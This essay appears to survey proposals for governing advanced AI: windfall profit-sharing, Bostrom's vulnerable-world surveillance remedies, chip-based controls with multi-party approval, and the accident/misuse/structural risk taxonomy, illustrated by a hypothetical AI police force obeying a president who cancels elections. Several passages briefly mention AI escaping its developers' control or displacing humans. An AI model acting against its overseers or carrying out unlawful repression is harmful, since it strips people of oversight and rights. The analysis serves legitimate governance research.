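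Investors might prefer a rival that had not signed and could keep all its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues said the project might not be worth pursuing if this problem proved unavoidable. They tentatively proposed donating shares instead of cash, which would let a company sell new investors a class of shares with a prior claim on the windfall.

### What companies had offered by 2026

No major AI company appears to have signed the clause. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had a similar rule, which capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, which shows how easily a company can undo a commitment it controls.

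The idea of sharing profits outlasted the details of the clause. *Democratising AI* (2023) treated profit-sharing as a goal of its own and described the clause as a middle way where taxes might not be enough. It also argued that people have a claim to the profits as contributors as well as bearers of risk, because the models were trained on their writing and other creative work. Bostrom and colleagues had not given this reason.

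By 2026 the discussion had moved from sharing profits to sharing equity. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated the idea of leading AI companies each giving 5% of their equity to American sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a 50% public stake (Hale, 2026, *'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'*). In one survey, 69% of respondents supported forcing the companies to hand over half their stock (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*).

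Anthropic made the most concrete commitment in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), a new fund would receive 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval. The board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund might give to charities or pay particular groups of people directly, and Anthropic ruled out using its shares for lobbying or political donations. About 20% of the company's shares would go to the "public good" if pledges by founders and employees are included, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

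Like the clause, the Anthropic fund grows with the company's success, and O'Keefe and colleagues had suggested shares as an alternative to cash. But the fund takes effect without a windfall, so it could help people much sooner. It is weaker in that Anthropic owns the fund outright and its board decides whether to make the later additions. Under the clause, a signatory owes a fixed amount to an outside body that can sue for it.

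In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Ethan Zuckerman (2026) argued that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. O'Keefe and colleagues had openly offered protection from hostile governments as a reason to sign. A selfish motive doesn't make the money less useful to its recipients, but the public would lose more than it gained if the gift exempted a company from rules that limit its power.

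### Income without control

The Windfall Clause shares income but leaves control with the company. In the example for 2060, the company's managers still decide what its AI does and who may use it, and the company keeps about $4.5 trillion before tax. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged this and said they had largely avoided the question of who should control advanced AI. Even when they proposed donating shares, they specified non-voting shares.

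The omission matters because they had warned that concentrated wealth could give a few shareholders disproportionate influence over society, perhaps for a long time. The clause reduces that wealth somewhat, and recipients could use their money to resist the company's lobbying. But it does nothing about companies that use their AI to gain power directly, or governments that do so without having signed as developers.

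O'Keefe and colleagues considered one scheme for sharing control, in which a public fund would buy shares in AI companies and give everyone votes they could not sell. The researchers thought the shares would be too expensive and that directors would resist, since boards can often block a buyer who reaches 10% or 15% of the shares. The share structure of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would make it impossible to buy meaningful control.

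A government could compel companies to hand over voting shares, but the public would control those shares only as long as it controlled the government. A president who no longer answered to the courts or the voters would control half the votes in every large AI company.

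## When concentrated power was treated as a safeguard

Bostrom and colleagues wanted to keep power from becoming too concentrated, but in the same paper they also wanted someone to be able to take drastic control of the world in an emergency, because they feared that some dangers might be too urgent for separate governments to settle by negotiation. Dafoe had a similar worry in the agenda. None of them said how much risk of tyranny they would accept in exchange for this protection.

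### Stabilising the world in an emergency

Bostrom and colleagues described several ways a failure to cooperate could end in catastrophe. Superintelligence might help someone invent a doomsday device that is cheap and easy to build. Developers racing to build superintelligence might neglect safety. Countries might also abandon protections, such as those for digital workers, because any country that kept them would lose business to the others.

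They proposed conditional stabilisation, meaning that if only drastic measures can prevent such a catastrophe, somebody should take them in time. Governments might need the option to establish a singleton, monitor the whole world intensively, or strictly suppress dangerous technology and scientific knowledge.

Suppressing knowledge can require concentrated power, even though it looks like the mildest option because it might affect only a few laboratories and journals. If the knowledge were a recipe for a plague that any biology student could follow, suppressing it everywhere would require surveillance to find out who was sharing it. The authorities would also need something close to a singleton to compel reluctant countries to join in.

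The word "if" also limits these powers less than it seems to, because nobody can build a global surveillance system quickly enough after a doomsday device appears. The system has to exist before anyone knows whether the world will need it. Bostrom and colleagues also didn't say who would end the emergency.

They considered two ways to prepare. One was for researchers and governments to gradually improve international institutions, using today's global problems as practice for larger ones. The other was "preferring development pathways that empower some actor with a decisive strategic advantage", which the actor could use to stabilise the world if necessary. But three pages later, they gave the same kind of advantage as a reason one actor might determine the whole future. An actor that could impose order on everyone could also impose anything else, so whether the advantage protects or threatens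 people depends mostly on what its holder wants.

Their preference for speed and decisiveness follows from the same concern, because a stabilising measure is useless if it comes too late. Suppose a court takes 30 days to review an order to close a laboratory, and the laboratory could publish a doomsday design in three days. To prevent publication, the order would have to take effect before the court ruled. It could lapse after 30 days unless the court confirmed it, but that would protect the laboratory only if the people with the power to close it obeyed the court.

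### The agenda's plans for ending a race

Dafoe saw a possible use for concentrated power in the race to build advanced AI. He reasoned that if close races are more dangerous than races with a clear leader, the leaders should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading to others. He thought it plausible that close races are more dangerous, but wanted researchers to test the idea. In a note, he cited an economic model in which competition is fiercest when the racers are far apart.

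He would have preferred an agreement. He conjectured that countries are more likely to cooperate if they can easily check each other's compliance and would lose little if a rival cheated. AI seemed unlikely to meet either condition. He was more hopeful that countries would come to share a fear of catastrophe, and that China and the West would get on better than the rivals in earlier arms races. American restrictions on the sale of AI chips to China have since made the second hope harder to sustain.

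He described four kinds of international body that might enforce an agreement. The weakest would set safety standards, so that everyone knew what counted as compliance. A stronger one would also check for violations and authorise countries to impose sanctions, much as the World Trade Organization does. A third could enforce the rules itself. The strongest would control the dangerous technology and hold a monopoly on strategically important AI, like the Atomic Development Authority that America proposed for nuclear technology in 1946.

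If a country secretly trained a forbidden system, the first body could only point out the violation, and the second could let other countries impose tariffs. The third could shut down the data centre. Under the fourth, the country would have no such data centre. But whoever captured the monopoly would control the world's most powerful technology, while a corrupt standards body could do little worse than publish bad standards. Dafoe called the first model "almost certainly worth pursuing and feasible" and urged great care in designing the others, especially the fourth.

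Dafoe also asked whether one or several racers could stabilise the world on their own without risking catastrophe. He referred readers to his section on ideal governance for the desirable properties of a "candidate world hegemon", but he never mentioned a hegemon again there. That section deals mainly with arrangements that countries might build together, and he admitted that it was the least developed part of the agenda.

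Dafoe described a general conflict between two principles he considered crucial, security and autonomy. Security included AI safety and conditional stabilisation, while autonomy included freedom, continuity and national sovereignty. He thought that several cooperating powers might keep the world safe, but that safety might instead require "concentration of power and authority". He therefore asked for the "least infringing" arrangement that would work. Bostrom and colleagues had not included this useful test in conditional stabilisation.

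Dafoe listed safeguards that countries have used against totalitarian capture and the tyranny of a majority: free and fair elections, protected political speech, independent courts, divided power, constitutional rights and federalism. These would be less reliable in a world authority. In a federation, a province with its own police and taxes can resist the central government, but member states would have nothing to match the world authority's monopoly on advanced AI. Dissidents also couldn't flee abroad, and no foreign army could remove the regime.

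### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom made the fullest case for emergency powers of this kind. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which he put down to luck.

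Bostrom imagined that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A ban on physics research would fail, because someone would rediscover or leak the secret. Governments could confiscate glass, but many cities would be destroyed first. He thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause such destruction whatever the punishment, which in a population of 7.6 billion means at least 7,600 people.

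Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, and no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People and governments also have such varied motives that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

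He defined devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He left open whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He divided the possible vulnerabilities into four types.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
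| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Homemade nuclear bombs | Preventive policing, and global governance if some states refuse to police |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause devastation | A nuclear first strike that the victim can't answer | Global governance |
| 2b | Many people each do slight damage that adds up to devastation | Far more severe global warming | Global governance, sometimes with more policing |
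| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk that even well-coordinated people would accept by mistake | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Greater caution |

Bostrom considered milder remedies but expected little from them on their own. He thought stopping all technological development would be unrealistic and a catastrophe in itself. Halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might reduce the first type of risk by only 5% or 10%, because in many scenarios the remaining people would be enough to destroy it. He wanted governments and scientists to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but some dangers may have no technical defence.

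That left preventive policing and global governance. For the first, Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a necklace with cameras and microphones, which he gave the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI examines the recordings in real time and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. He estimated that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. The policy paper's figures give a total of about $1.1 trillion, which is 0.8% of 2017 world output after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries, or 1.3% without the adjustment.

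Global governance would deal with states. An effective world body could order every country to give up a dangerous weapon and inspect them all for compliance. Under the hypothesis, a single superpower could also fill this role if it were dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone in an emergency. The body would not have to use "only fully legitimate means", though Bostrom accepted that legitimacy might be attractive for other reasons. Nothing in the agenda comes as close to describing the candidate hegemon, and this description sets very few requirements for one.

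Bostrom classed a race to build superintelligence under type 2a, where a few powerful actors have bad incentives. He doubted that surveillance of ordinary citizens would help much with that type, and thought it might worsen conflict between states. His case for global governance is therefore more relevant to AI than his case for the Panopticon, which rests mainly on homemade bombs and plagues.

### The danger in the remedies

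Bostrom acknowledged that better methods of social control could protect despots from rebellion. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it might be "game over for political progress", because the regime could forbid any experiment that might reveal a better way to live.

In a note, he imagined rulers willing to kill a large part of their own population to stay in power. Today this would usually cause revolts and wreck the economy, but AI police could suppress the revolts and robots could do the work. He added that such rulers would probably have less reason to kill, since the same machines would make them secure and rich. He counted the scenario as a special case of type 2a. So automated repression can be a vulnerability by his own definitions, and a surveillance system built to stop homemade bombs could help create it.

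Bostrom doubted that governments could rely on waiting until a black ball appears before building anything so dangerous, though they might prefer to. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew for decades that nuclear war could annihilate them, yet achieved only limited disarmament. A recipe for mass destruction might leave governments only hours or days to respond.

He therefore considered building the surveillance system early and leaving most of it switched off, which he called "turnkey totalitarianism". To make the system harder to abuse, he suggested requiring permission from several independent parties before it could run and showing officials only the information they needed.

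Bostrom had two replies for people who still found the risk of totalitarianism too high. A careful project started in calm times might reduce the overall risk by pre-empting a more dangerous one started in a panic. And even if the project increased the risk, the protection it offered might be worth it. He reached no overall verdict and said little about the drawbacks of his remedies, partly because he thought they were well known. But people can know about a drawback and still underestimate it, so his paper is better evidence that central control has benefits than that those benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

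### Objections and replies

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warned against relying too much on governance. Bostrom could answer that his hypothesis needs only one black ball, not a general trend. But the strength of his argument depends on how likely that ball is, and there is less reason to build a Panopticon if the world isn't growing more vulnerable.

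A second objection to Bostrom's proposal is that if disorderly research produces the dangerous inventions, governments could supervise laboratories and leave everyone else alone. Bostrom partly agreed, and as first steps he suggested tracking key biological materials and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a DNA synthesis machine. He warned that such measures cover only the dangers people already expect, and perhaps only for a time.

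The sharpest criticism came partly from inside Bostrom's own Future of Humanity Institute, where Carla Zoe Cremer worked. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), she and Luke Kemp, who worked at a similar centre in Cambridge, criticised how researchers study existential risk. They thought existing approaches might even increase harm, and wanted researchers to account for the dangers of exceptional actions taken to prevent catastrophes.

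Cremer and Kemp argued that the most influential approach, which measures a catastrophe by the future value it destroys, might be especially open to "securitisation and misuse". To securitise a problem is to treat it as a matter of national security, which often puts it beyond ordinary political limits. With the 10,000 trillion future lives in Dafoe's 2017 calculation, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 10 billion lives. An official who believed this could justify almost any abuse of people alive today by claiming a tiny reduction in risk that nobody could check.

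Cremer and Kemp also objected to who was making the judgments. They called the approach undemocratic because most people don't share its values, and because it suits elites who contribute to the risk. They noted that the Future of Humanity Institute had taken money from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. They wanted a more diverse field, better methods of risk assessment and democratic control over policy recommendations.

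Defenders of the field have some good replies. Bostrom set his threshold for devastation far below extinction, so people who care only about those alive today also have reason to worry about black-ball technologies. Researchers don't have to represent humanity to study a neglected danger, any more than specialists in a rare disease do. This second reply defends research better than it defends remedies, because the people who would have to wear the surveillance necklaces have a strong claim to decide whether anyone should.

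Democratic approval might not protect minorities either. Bostrom expected that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Voters might well choose the Panopticon, and minorities would then need the courts and constitutional rights that Dafoe lists.

### Which probabilities decide the question

Comparing expected losses helps to locate the disagreement. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe without central control, *r* the share of that risk that control would remove, and *t* the amount by which control would raise the chance of lasting tyranny. If *D* is the loss from a catastrophe and *T* the loss from tyranny, central control is better when *p* × *r* × *D* is greater than *t* × *T*.

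In the first row below, control removes 80% of a 10% risk and raises the risk of tyranny by five percentage points. Each later row doubles or halves one assumption. The numbers are illustrative, and *D* is 100 in every row.

| Assumption | *p* | *r* | *t* | *T* | Loss avoided | Loss added | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 80% | 5 | 100 | 8 | 5 | Control |
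| Catastrophe is less likely | 5% | 80% | 5 | 100 | 4 | 5 | No control |
| Control works less well | 10% | 40% | 5 | 100 | 4 | 5 | No control |
| Control is more likely to end in tyranny | 10% | 80% | 10 | 100 | 8 | 10 | No control |
| Tyranny is twice as bad | 10% | 80% | 5 | 200 | 8 | 10 | No control |

Any one of these changes reverses the answer. Bostrom wrote that the reason for central control is roughly proportional to the probability of his hypothesis, *p*. That is right, but it leaves out the effectiveness of control, *r*, which varies with the danger and might be close to zero for mass surveillance used against an AI race.

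The relative size of the two losses may matter most. Humanity could recover from a disaster that killed 15% of people, but perhaps not from a tyranny nobody could remove. If such a tyranny were ten times as bad as the disaster, control in the starting case would be worthwhile only if it raised the risk of tyranny by less than 0.8 percentage points. If the disaster were extinction and tyranny were half as bad, control could raise the risk by up to 16 percentage points and still be worthwhile. People who care most about the distant future therefore shouldn't accept permanent tyranny to avoid a disaster that humanity would survive.

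Bostrom's argument about calm and panic is a claim that *t* could be negative. Suppose that without a careful project there is a 20% chance that a great scare sets off a crash programme, and that half of such programmes end in tyranny. The risk of tyranny is then 10%. If a careful project always replaces the crash programme and carries a 5% risk of tyranny, it makes both tyranny and catastrophe less likely. But a frightened government might take over the careful system and remove its safeguards, in which case the early start would have saved that government several years of work.

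The risk of tyranny also grows the longer central control lasts. If the risk is 0.5% each year, it reaches about 5% over ten years and 39% over a century. Temporary control is much safer, but it is enough only if the danger it guards against passes, and Bostrom thought some vulnerabilities might never close.

### Controlling AI through its chips

Later researchers tried to design forms of control that would concentrate less power. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) examined how governments could influence the development of advanced AI through the specialised chips used to train it. Developers need thousands of these chips, a few companies dominate their production, and large data centres are hard to hide. The researchers, several of them from GovAI and OpenAI, disagreed about which measures were desirable and presented them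 as possibilities.

One proposal was a joint international project, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. Its members would share the cost of a huge computing cluster and might build the most advanced systems together. Sastry and colleagues thought such a project could be more legitimate than one run by a company, and that members could pause it if they had safety concerns. As members contributed more, they would find it harder to hide a rival project of similar size.

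But the project might greatly expand the power of international organisations, and nobody has agreed on how to govern it. In the worst case, an oppressive government could monopolise the technology. Sastry and colleagues cited Caplan's essay on totalitarianism for this danger. A single national project would have even fewer outside checks, since no foreign partner could withhold money or demand a pause. It would end the race between that country's companies but not the race with other countries, so it might reduce the risk of catastrophe by less while adding a similar risk of tyranny.

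Governments could also buy most of the leading chips and release them gradually, to control the pace of AI development. Sastry and colleagues warned that this "compute reserve" might give too much power to the officials who ran it.

Another possibility was to make large training runs impossible unless several parties approved them with cryptographic signatures, just as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. If five parties decided independently, and each had a 50% chance of approving a dangerous run and a 90% chance of approving a safe one, only about 3% of dangerous runs would go ahead, but about 41% of safe ones would be blocked. Sastry and colleagues saw that the scheme would both spread power and concentrate it, because no one could act alone but each party could block everyone else. A party might use its veto to extract favours or hold back a competitor.

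They also proposed limits on the controls, such as legal safeguards, regular reviews and the exclusion of consumer devices. By their estimate, AI chips for data centres made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so governments could watch them closely and leave almost all other computing alone. This is far narrower surveillance than Bostrom's necklaces. It may not stay narrow, because developers need less computing power each year to build a system with a given level of ability. Once dangerous systems can run on ordinary computers, governments will have to rely on other defences or start monitoring everyone's machines.

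## Accident, misuse and structure: where a dictatorship fits

Controls on AI chips can restrain a developer who breaks a government's rules, but not a government that is turning into a dictatorship. Knowing what sort of risk a dictatorship is helps in finding remedies that might restrain such a government. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a way to sort AI risks in a February 2019 Lawfare article. Researchers still use it, though they disagree about exactly what it sorts.

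### The last step before the harm

Most analysts at the time divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse risks come from people who use AI unethically, and the clearest cases involve malicious intent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples were fake videos made to disrupt politics and explosive-carrying drones that find their own targets. Accident risks come from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits somebody. People worried about misuse discussed reviewing AI research before publication, while those worried about accidents tried to make systems more reliable and easier to understand.

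Zwetsloot and Dafoe found both categories useful but thought they drew attention to the last step before the harm, either a person misusing the technology or a system going wrong. Policymakers who think this way tend to write ethical guidelines, restrict obviously dangerous technology and punish the culprits. They may miss chances to act much earlier.

The railways of 1914 illustrate the problem. European armies relied on trains to reach the front, and the timetables interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent view, this helped turn a crisis among fearful, mostly defensive governments into a continental war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, so their part in the war was neither an accident nor misuse. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged, but the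 argument requires only that they could have had this effect.

They therefore added a structural perspective, which concerns how technology changes the environment in which people make decisions, including their incentives. The three perspectives differ in whose behaviour would have to change for the risk to fall. If changing one malicious person's motives or access would be enough, the problem looks like misuse. If one engineer could have prevented it by being more careful or competent, it looks like an accident. Sometimes the risk would stay about the same whichever single person changed. The structure then deserves attention, just as it may be more useful after an avalanche to ask why the slope was so steep than who set it off.

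### How AI changes incentives, and how incentives change AI

Zwetsloot and Dafoe split the structural perspective into two questions. One is whether AI could pressure even competent, well-meaning decision-makers into dangerous decisions. Their main example was nuclear deterrence, which depends on each country being able to strike back. If AI helped one country find its rival's hidden missiles and submarines, the rival might fear losing them and fire first in a crisis. AI would have made war more likely even if no AI weapons were used in it. AI could create similar pressure in cyber conflict if it helps attackers more than defenders, because governments would have more reason to break into each other's networks early.

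The other question is whether existing incentives cause harms that look like accidents or misuse. In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

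Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can relieve such pressure by making every company follow the same safety rules. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the main obstacle to this was that regulators often lack money and expertise. Between countries, no authority can impose rules, so a government may adopt autonomous weapons it considers unsafe because it expects its enemies to have them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join the field, since many of them study how bad outcomes arise without anyone intending them.

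They also called for shared norms and institutions. Countries would have to agree on what the problem is and where to draw lines, and be able to detect and punish violations. This is hard, but they cited the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as evidence that rivals can do it. In their view, leaders cooperate once they realise that everyone would gain from a lower risk.

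### What Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about power

Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not mention authoritarian or totalitarian rule, although less than six months earlier Dafoe had listed robust totalitarianism first among four catastrophic risks. They included the other three in some form, as accidents, nuclear escalation and competition that makes people sacrifice safety.

The article comes closest to the subject in one sentence on social and economic harms. AI might lead to monopolistic markets if it gives large companies a growing advantage, to labour displacement if machines become a better investment than workers, and to privacy erosion if data becomes easier to collect, share and sell. In the agenda, Dafoe had linked similar changes to the balance of power between citizens and rulers. Here the concern seems to be commercial use of data more than state surveillance, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe added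 that privacy erosion could also be malicious.

Governments appear in the article as regulators that may be short of staff or as countries afraid of their neighbours, but not as threats to their own citizens. One innocent explanation is that Zwetsloot and Dafoe were writing a short article for readers interested in national security. Another is that they saw a dictator's use of AI as plain misuse, which analysts already covered well, so it would have been a poor example of what the old categories left out.

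### A president with obedient police

A president's police force might consist mostly of AI systems that identify suspects, plan arrests and send out robots. If the president cancelled the next election and the systems detained the opposition's organisers and cleared the streets exactly as ordered, that would not be an accident.

The case is easy to read as misuse, because one person wants a harmful result and the election would go ahead if that person changed their mind. This reading suggests several remedies. Parliament could impeach the president, prosecutors could threaten prison, the law could require a judge to approve mass arrests, and the manufacturer could design the machines to refuse unlawful orders.

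But the president may appoint the prosecutors and choose the manufacturer. Removing this president would also leave the machines in place for the next one, and focusing on one culprit diverts attention from everyone who sold, bought and paid for the machines.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes two kinds of intentional harm, "harm by design" and "AI misuse". A system that the president ordered for crushing protests is harmful by design, and the remedy is to avoid building it. If a city bought the system to catch burglars and the president took it over, this is misuse, and the remedy is to control who can give the system new tasks.

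The structural reading starts long before the president's decision. Human officers might refuse to arrest the opposition, but AI police would not, so a president who would once have retired may now be tempted to stay. Incentives also shaped the machines. The interior ministry wanted to save on salaries, and a manufacturer that built in a judge's veto might have lost the contract to one that didn't. Competition can make products safer when buyers care about safety, as many parents do when they choose a car, but here the buyer is the government and the danger falls on other people.

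On this reading, the country should keep enough human officers that their refusal to follow orders would matter, divide command of the machines among regions, and stop any one office from changing the machines' instructions. It might even offer former presidents some protection from prosecution, so that they are less afraid to leave office. But focusing so much on incentives risks obscuring the fact that somebody chose to cancel the election, and that fear of punishment might have stopped them.

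Zwetsloot and Dafoe's hope for cooperation also applies poorly to dictatorship. Two countries can both gain by avoiding a nuclear war, but a successful dictator gains from the dictatorship. The time to make a deal is earlier, while several politicians still have some chance of winning office, as with a deal over the gains from superintelligence.

The test can give either answer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose five presidents serve one after another, and each has a 10% chance of trying to cancel an election. One attempt in ten succeeds with human police, and eight in ten succeed with AI police. The chance that the country loses its elections during these five presidencies is then about 5% with human police and 34% with AI police. If the first president were completely honest, the 34% would fall only to 28%. Changing one person makes little difference, so the risk is structural.

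Now suppose the first president has already decided to attempt a coup. With AI police, the risk over all five presidencies is about 86%, and changing that president's mind would cut it to 28%. The test now points to misuse, although the country and its machines are the same. The result depends on timing, because the president matters most on the eve of the coup, while the machines matter most years ahead, when nobody knows who will hold office.

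The case therefore involves both misuse and structure, and the remedies for each can be combined. In the first version of the example, halving the chance that each president tries would reduce the overall risk from 34% to about 18%, as would halving the chance that an attempt succeeds. Doing both would reduce it to about 10%. Structural remedies could reduce the risk by more than calculated here, because fewer presidents will try something that usually fails.

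### Is "structural" a category at all?

Sam Clarke of GovAI and Jess Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), argued that structure is primarily a perspective, not a fixed list of risks. Researchers can apply it to any risk, including accidents and misuse. It therefore makes no sense to ask what share of existential risk from AI is structural, or how much effort to spend on structural risk as a whole. Researchers can still ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk, and how much changing them would reduce it.

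This mostly matches the 2019 article, in which Zwetsloot and Dafoe almost always called structure a "perspective". They also wrote of "structural risks" near the end, so readers had some reason to treat structure as a third category of risk, alongside accident and misuse.

Clarke and Whittlestone still found two groups of risks that the perspective helps people notice. The first is AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash or companies handing more and more control to AI because their competitors do. The second is harms that need not involve AI directly but that AI makes more likely, such as nuclear war. They put monopolistic markets and the erosion of privacy by surveillance in the second group and noted that neither requires bad intentions. Both groups overlap with misuse and accidents. The president's coup would belong in the first group, as misuse with structural causes.

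Clarke later doubted that the scheme was worth the trouble. In a comment under the post, Clarke wrote that things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture, and that sorting risks by which of these is "mostly" to blame adds confusion. This is a fair objection to sorting risks, but less of an objection to using all three causes as a checklist, which is how they helped in the AI police case.

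David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, attacked the older pair of categories more directly in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). He objected mainly to the idea that every risk must be one or the other. He thought that most existential risk from AI was structural, like climate change. He argued that calling a disaster an accident excuses developers who should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests that someone set out to destroy the world. Hardly anyone wants that, in his view, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everybody for a large personal benefit.

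Several readers defended the word "accident". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural", not "accident", suggested that nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger called this a good point. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep distinguishing an AI that kills everyone against its makers' wishes from one that kills everyone because its makers wanted it to, since newcomers often assume that any talk of AI catastrophe is about the second.

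Krueger's argument works well for extinction but much less well for dictatorship, because almost nobody wants humanity to die out, whereas many people have wanted to rule a country without elections. Rob Bensinger similarly said in the discussion that the distinction becomes clearer once people think about more than extinction. He mentioned global totalitarianism as a small but real risk if the alignment problem is solved, and treated it as something the AI's developers would intend. If somebody tried to become dictator with an AI they couldn't control, he would count the result as an accident, because their wishes would no longer affect the outcome.

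Another reader, Evan Murphy, thought "misuse" was still the right word for cases where operators use an obedient AI for bad ends. Krueger partly agreed but wanted people to concentrate on human extinction, because arguments about lesser wrongs easily become too political and make coordination harder. That advice would leave most dictatorships out of the discussion. It also assumes that disputes about power can wait until people have cooperated on safety, even though the same governments would be involved in both.

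A comment under Clarke and Whittlestone's post offered a finer, five-grade scale borrowed from law. Applying it to the AI police spreads responsibility across the whole chain of events.

| Grade | State of mind | Someone in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wants the result | The president who cancels the election |
| Oblique intent | Knows the result will follow but is after something else | A manufacturer who knows what the robots are for and wants the money |
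| Recklessness | Knows it might follow | A legislator who funds the robots despite warnings |
| Negligence | Should have known | A minister who never asks who can change the robots' orders |
| Accident | Could not have been expected to know | An engineer who wrote software years earlier to count football crowds |

The scale addresses Krueger's complaint, because most people who build dangerous AI would fall in the middle of it. It also assigns blame that a structural account can leave out. But it grades people's states of mind, not their influence. A court would punish the president more severely than the negligent minister, even though the minister may have had the best chance to prevent the coup.

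### Three perspectives on advanced AI

In his 2020 essay for effective altruists, Dafoe connected structural risk to the broader question of what advanced AI will be like. He described three perspectives and thought all of them useful.

From the superintelligence perspective, the future contains one or a few superintelligent agents, and the main dangers are loss of control and a race in which developers neglect safety. If a developer succeeds, it has to decide how to organise control over the system and share the proceeds. Dafoe called this problem "constitution design".

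The ecology perspective replaces the single agent with many kinds of AI systems. Some might act like agents and others more like services or companies, and together they could exceed human abilities. Dafoe mentioned Robin Hanson's picture of an economy in which digital minds gradually displace biological humans without a single moment of takeover.

The third perspective treats AI as a general-purpose technology that changes most parts of the economy and society, as steam power and electricity did. Even ordinary AI could then reduce workers' share of income, help a few companies dominate their markets, shift military power, and make surveillance and repression cheaper.

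Dafoe thought that most people who worry about superintelligence look for misuse or accidents, because they imagine a moment just before disaster when somebody could have acted better. The other two perspectives, especially the third, reveal structural risks. His example was the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, tank warfare, strategic bombing and climate change. It is hard to name one person whose better behaviour would have prevented any of these.

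The structural account now included the easier repression that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had left out in 2019, with totalitarianism as the extreme case. This improves on treating every dictatorship as misuse, because easier repression can tempt rulers in many countries. The comparison with the combustion engine is imperfect, though, because dictators want their power, while nobody wanted climate change.

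Each perspective also suggests a different kind of dictator. If a single superintelligence gives its owner overwhelming power, the owner's character matters a great deal, and the test will usually point to misuse. If AI is a general-purpose technology, thousands of purchases of cameras, databases and drones could give a later leader the means to establish a dictatorship. In an ecology of AI systems, a group of companies might acquire most of the power through ordinary competition, without anyone planning to seize it.

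The perspectives also lead to different priorities. Someone who expects superintelligence soon should concentrate on the few groups likely to build it, while someone who expects slower and wider change needs to know far more about politics and economics. Dafoe compared the work on politics and economics to reducing smoking, which can save more lives than chemotherapy even though it acts long before the disease. He wanted the field to do both kinds of work, since nobody knew which perspective would prove most accurate.

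### From the classroom to the risk lists

Newcomers learned the idea partly through teaching. In the discussion of Krueger's post, the researcher Scott Emmons asked where the term "structural" came from, since safety engineers usually say "systemic". Another reader had learned it from the Lawfare article, which was in the curriculum of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course on the risks of advanced AI. This is only one person's recollection, but it shows that the article was being used to teach new researchers by January 2023.

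Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, wrote that research specifically on structural risk remained limited, apart from work on nuclear weapons, deterrence and rapid social change. Kilian adopted Clarke and Whittlestone's two groups and added a third for feedback loops, in which each reaction makes the next one more likely. For example, when one company hurries, another releases its system sooner, and governments that fear falling behind then give both more money.

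Kilian named trust, power and incentives as three forces behind structural risks, and traced each from individuals up to the whole world. Power is thus a cause in this account as well as a result. In one of Kilian's loops, governments in a hurry to adopt AI rely on the few leading companies, which strengthens those companies and makes the governments more dependent on them. Kilian called this a subtle form of state capture. Unlike the president in the earlier example, who captures a state from the top, these companies could acquire much of its power without holding any office.

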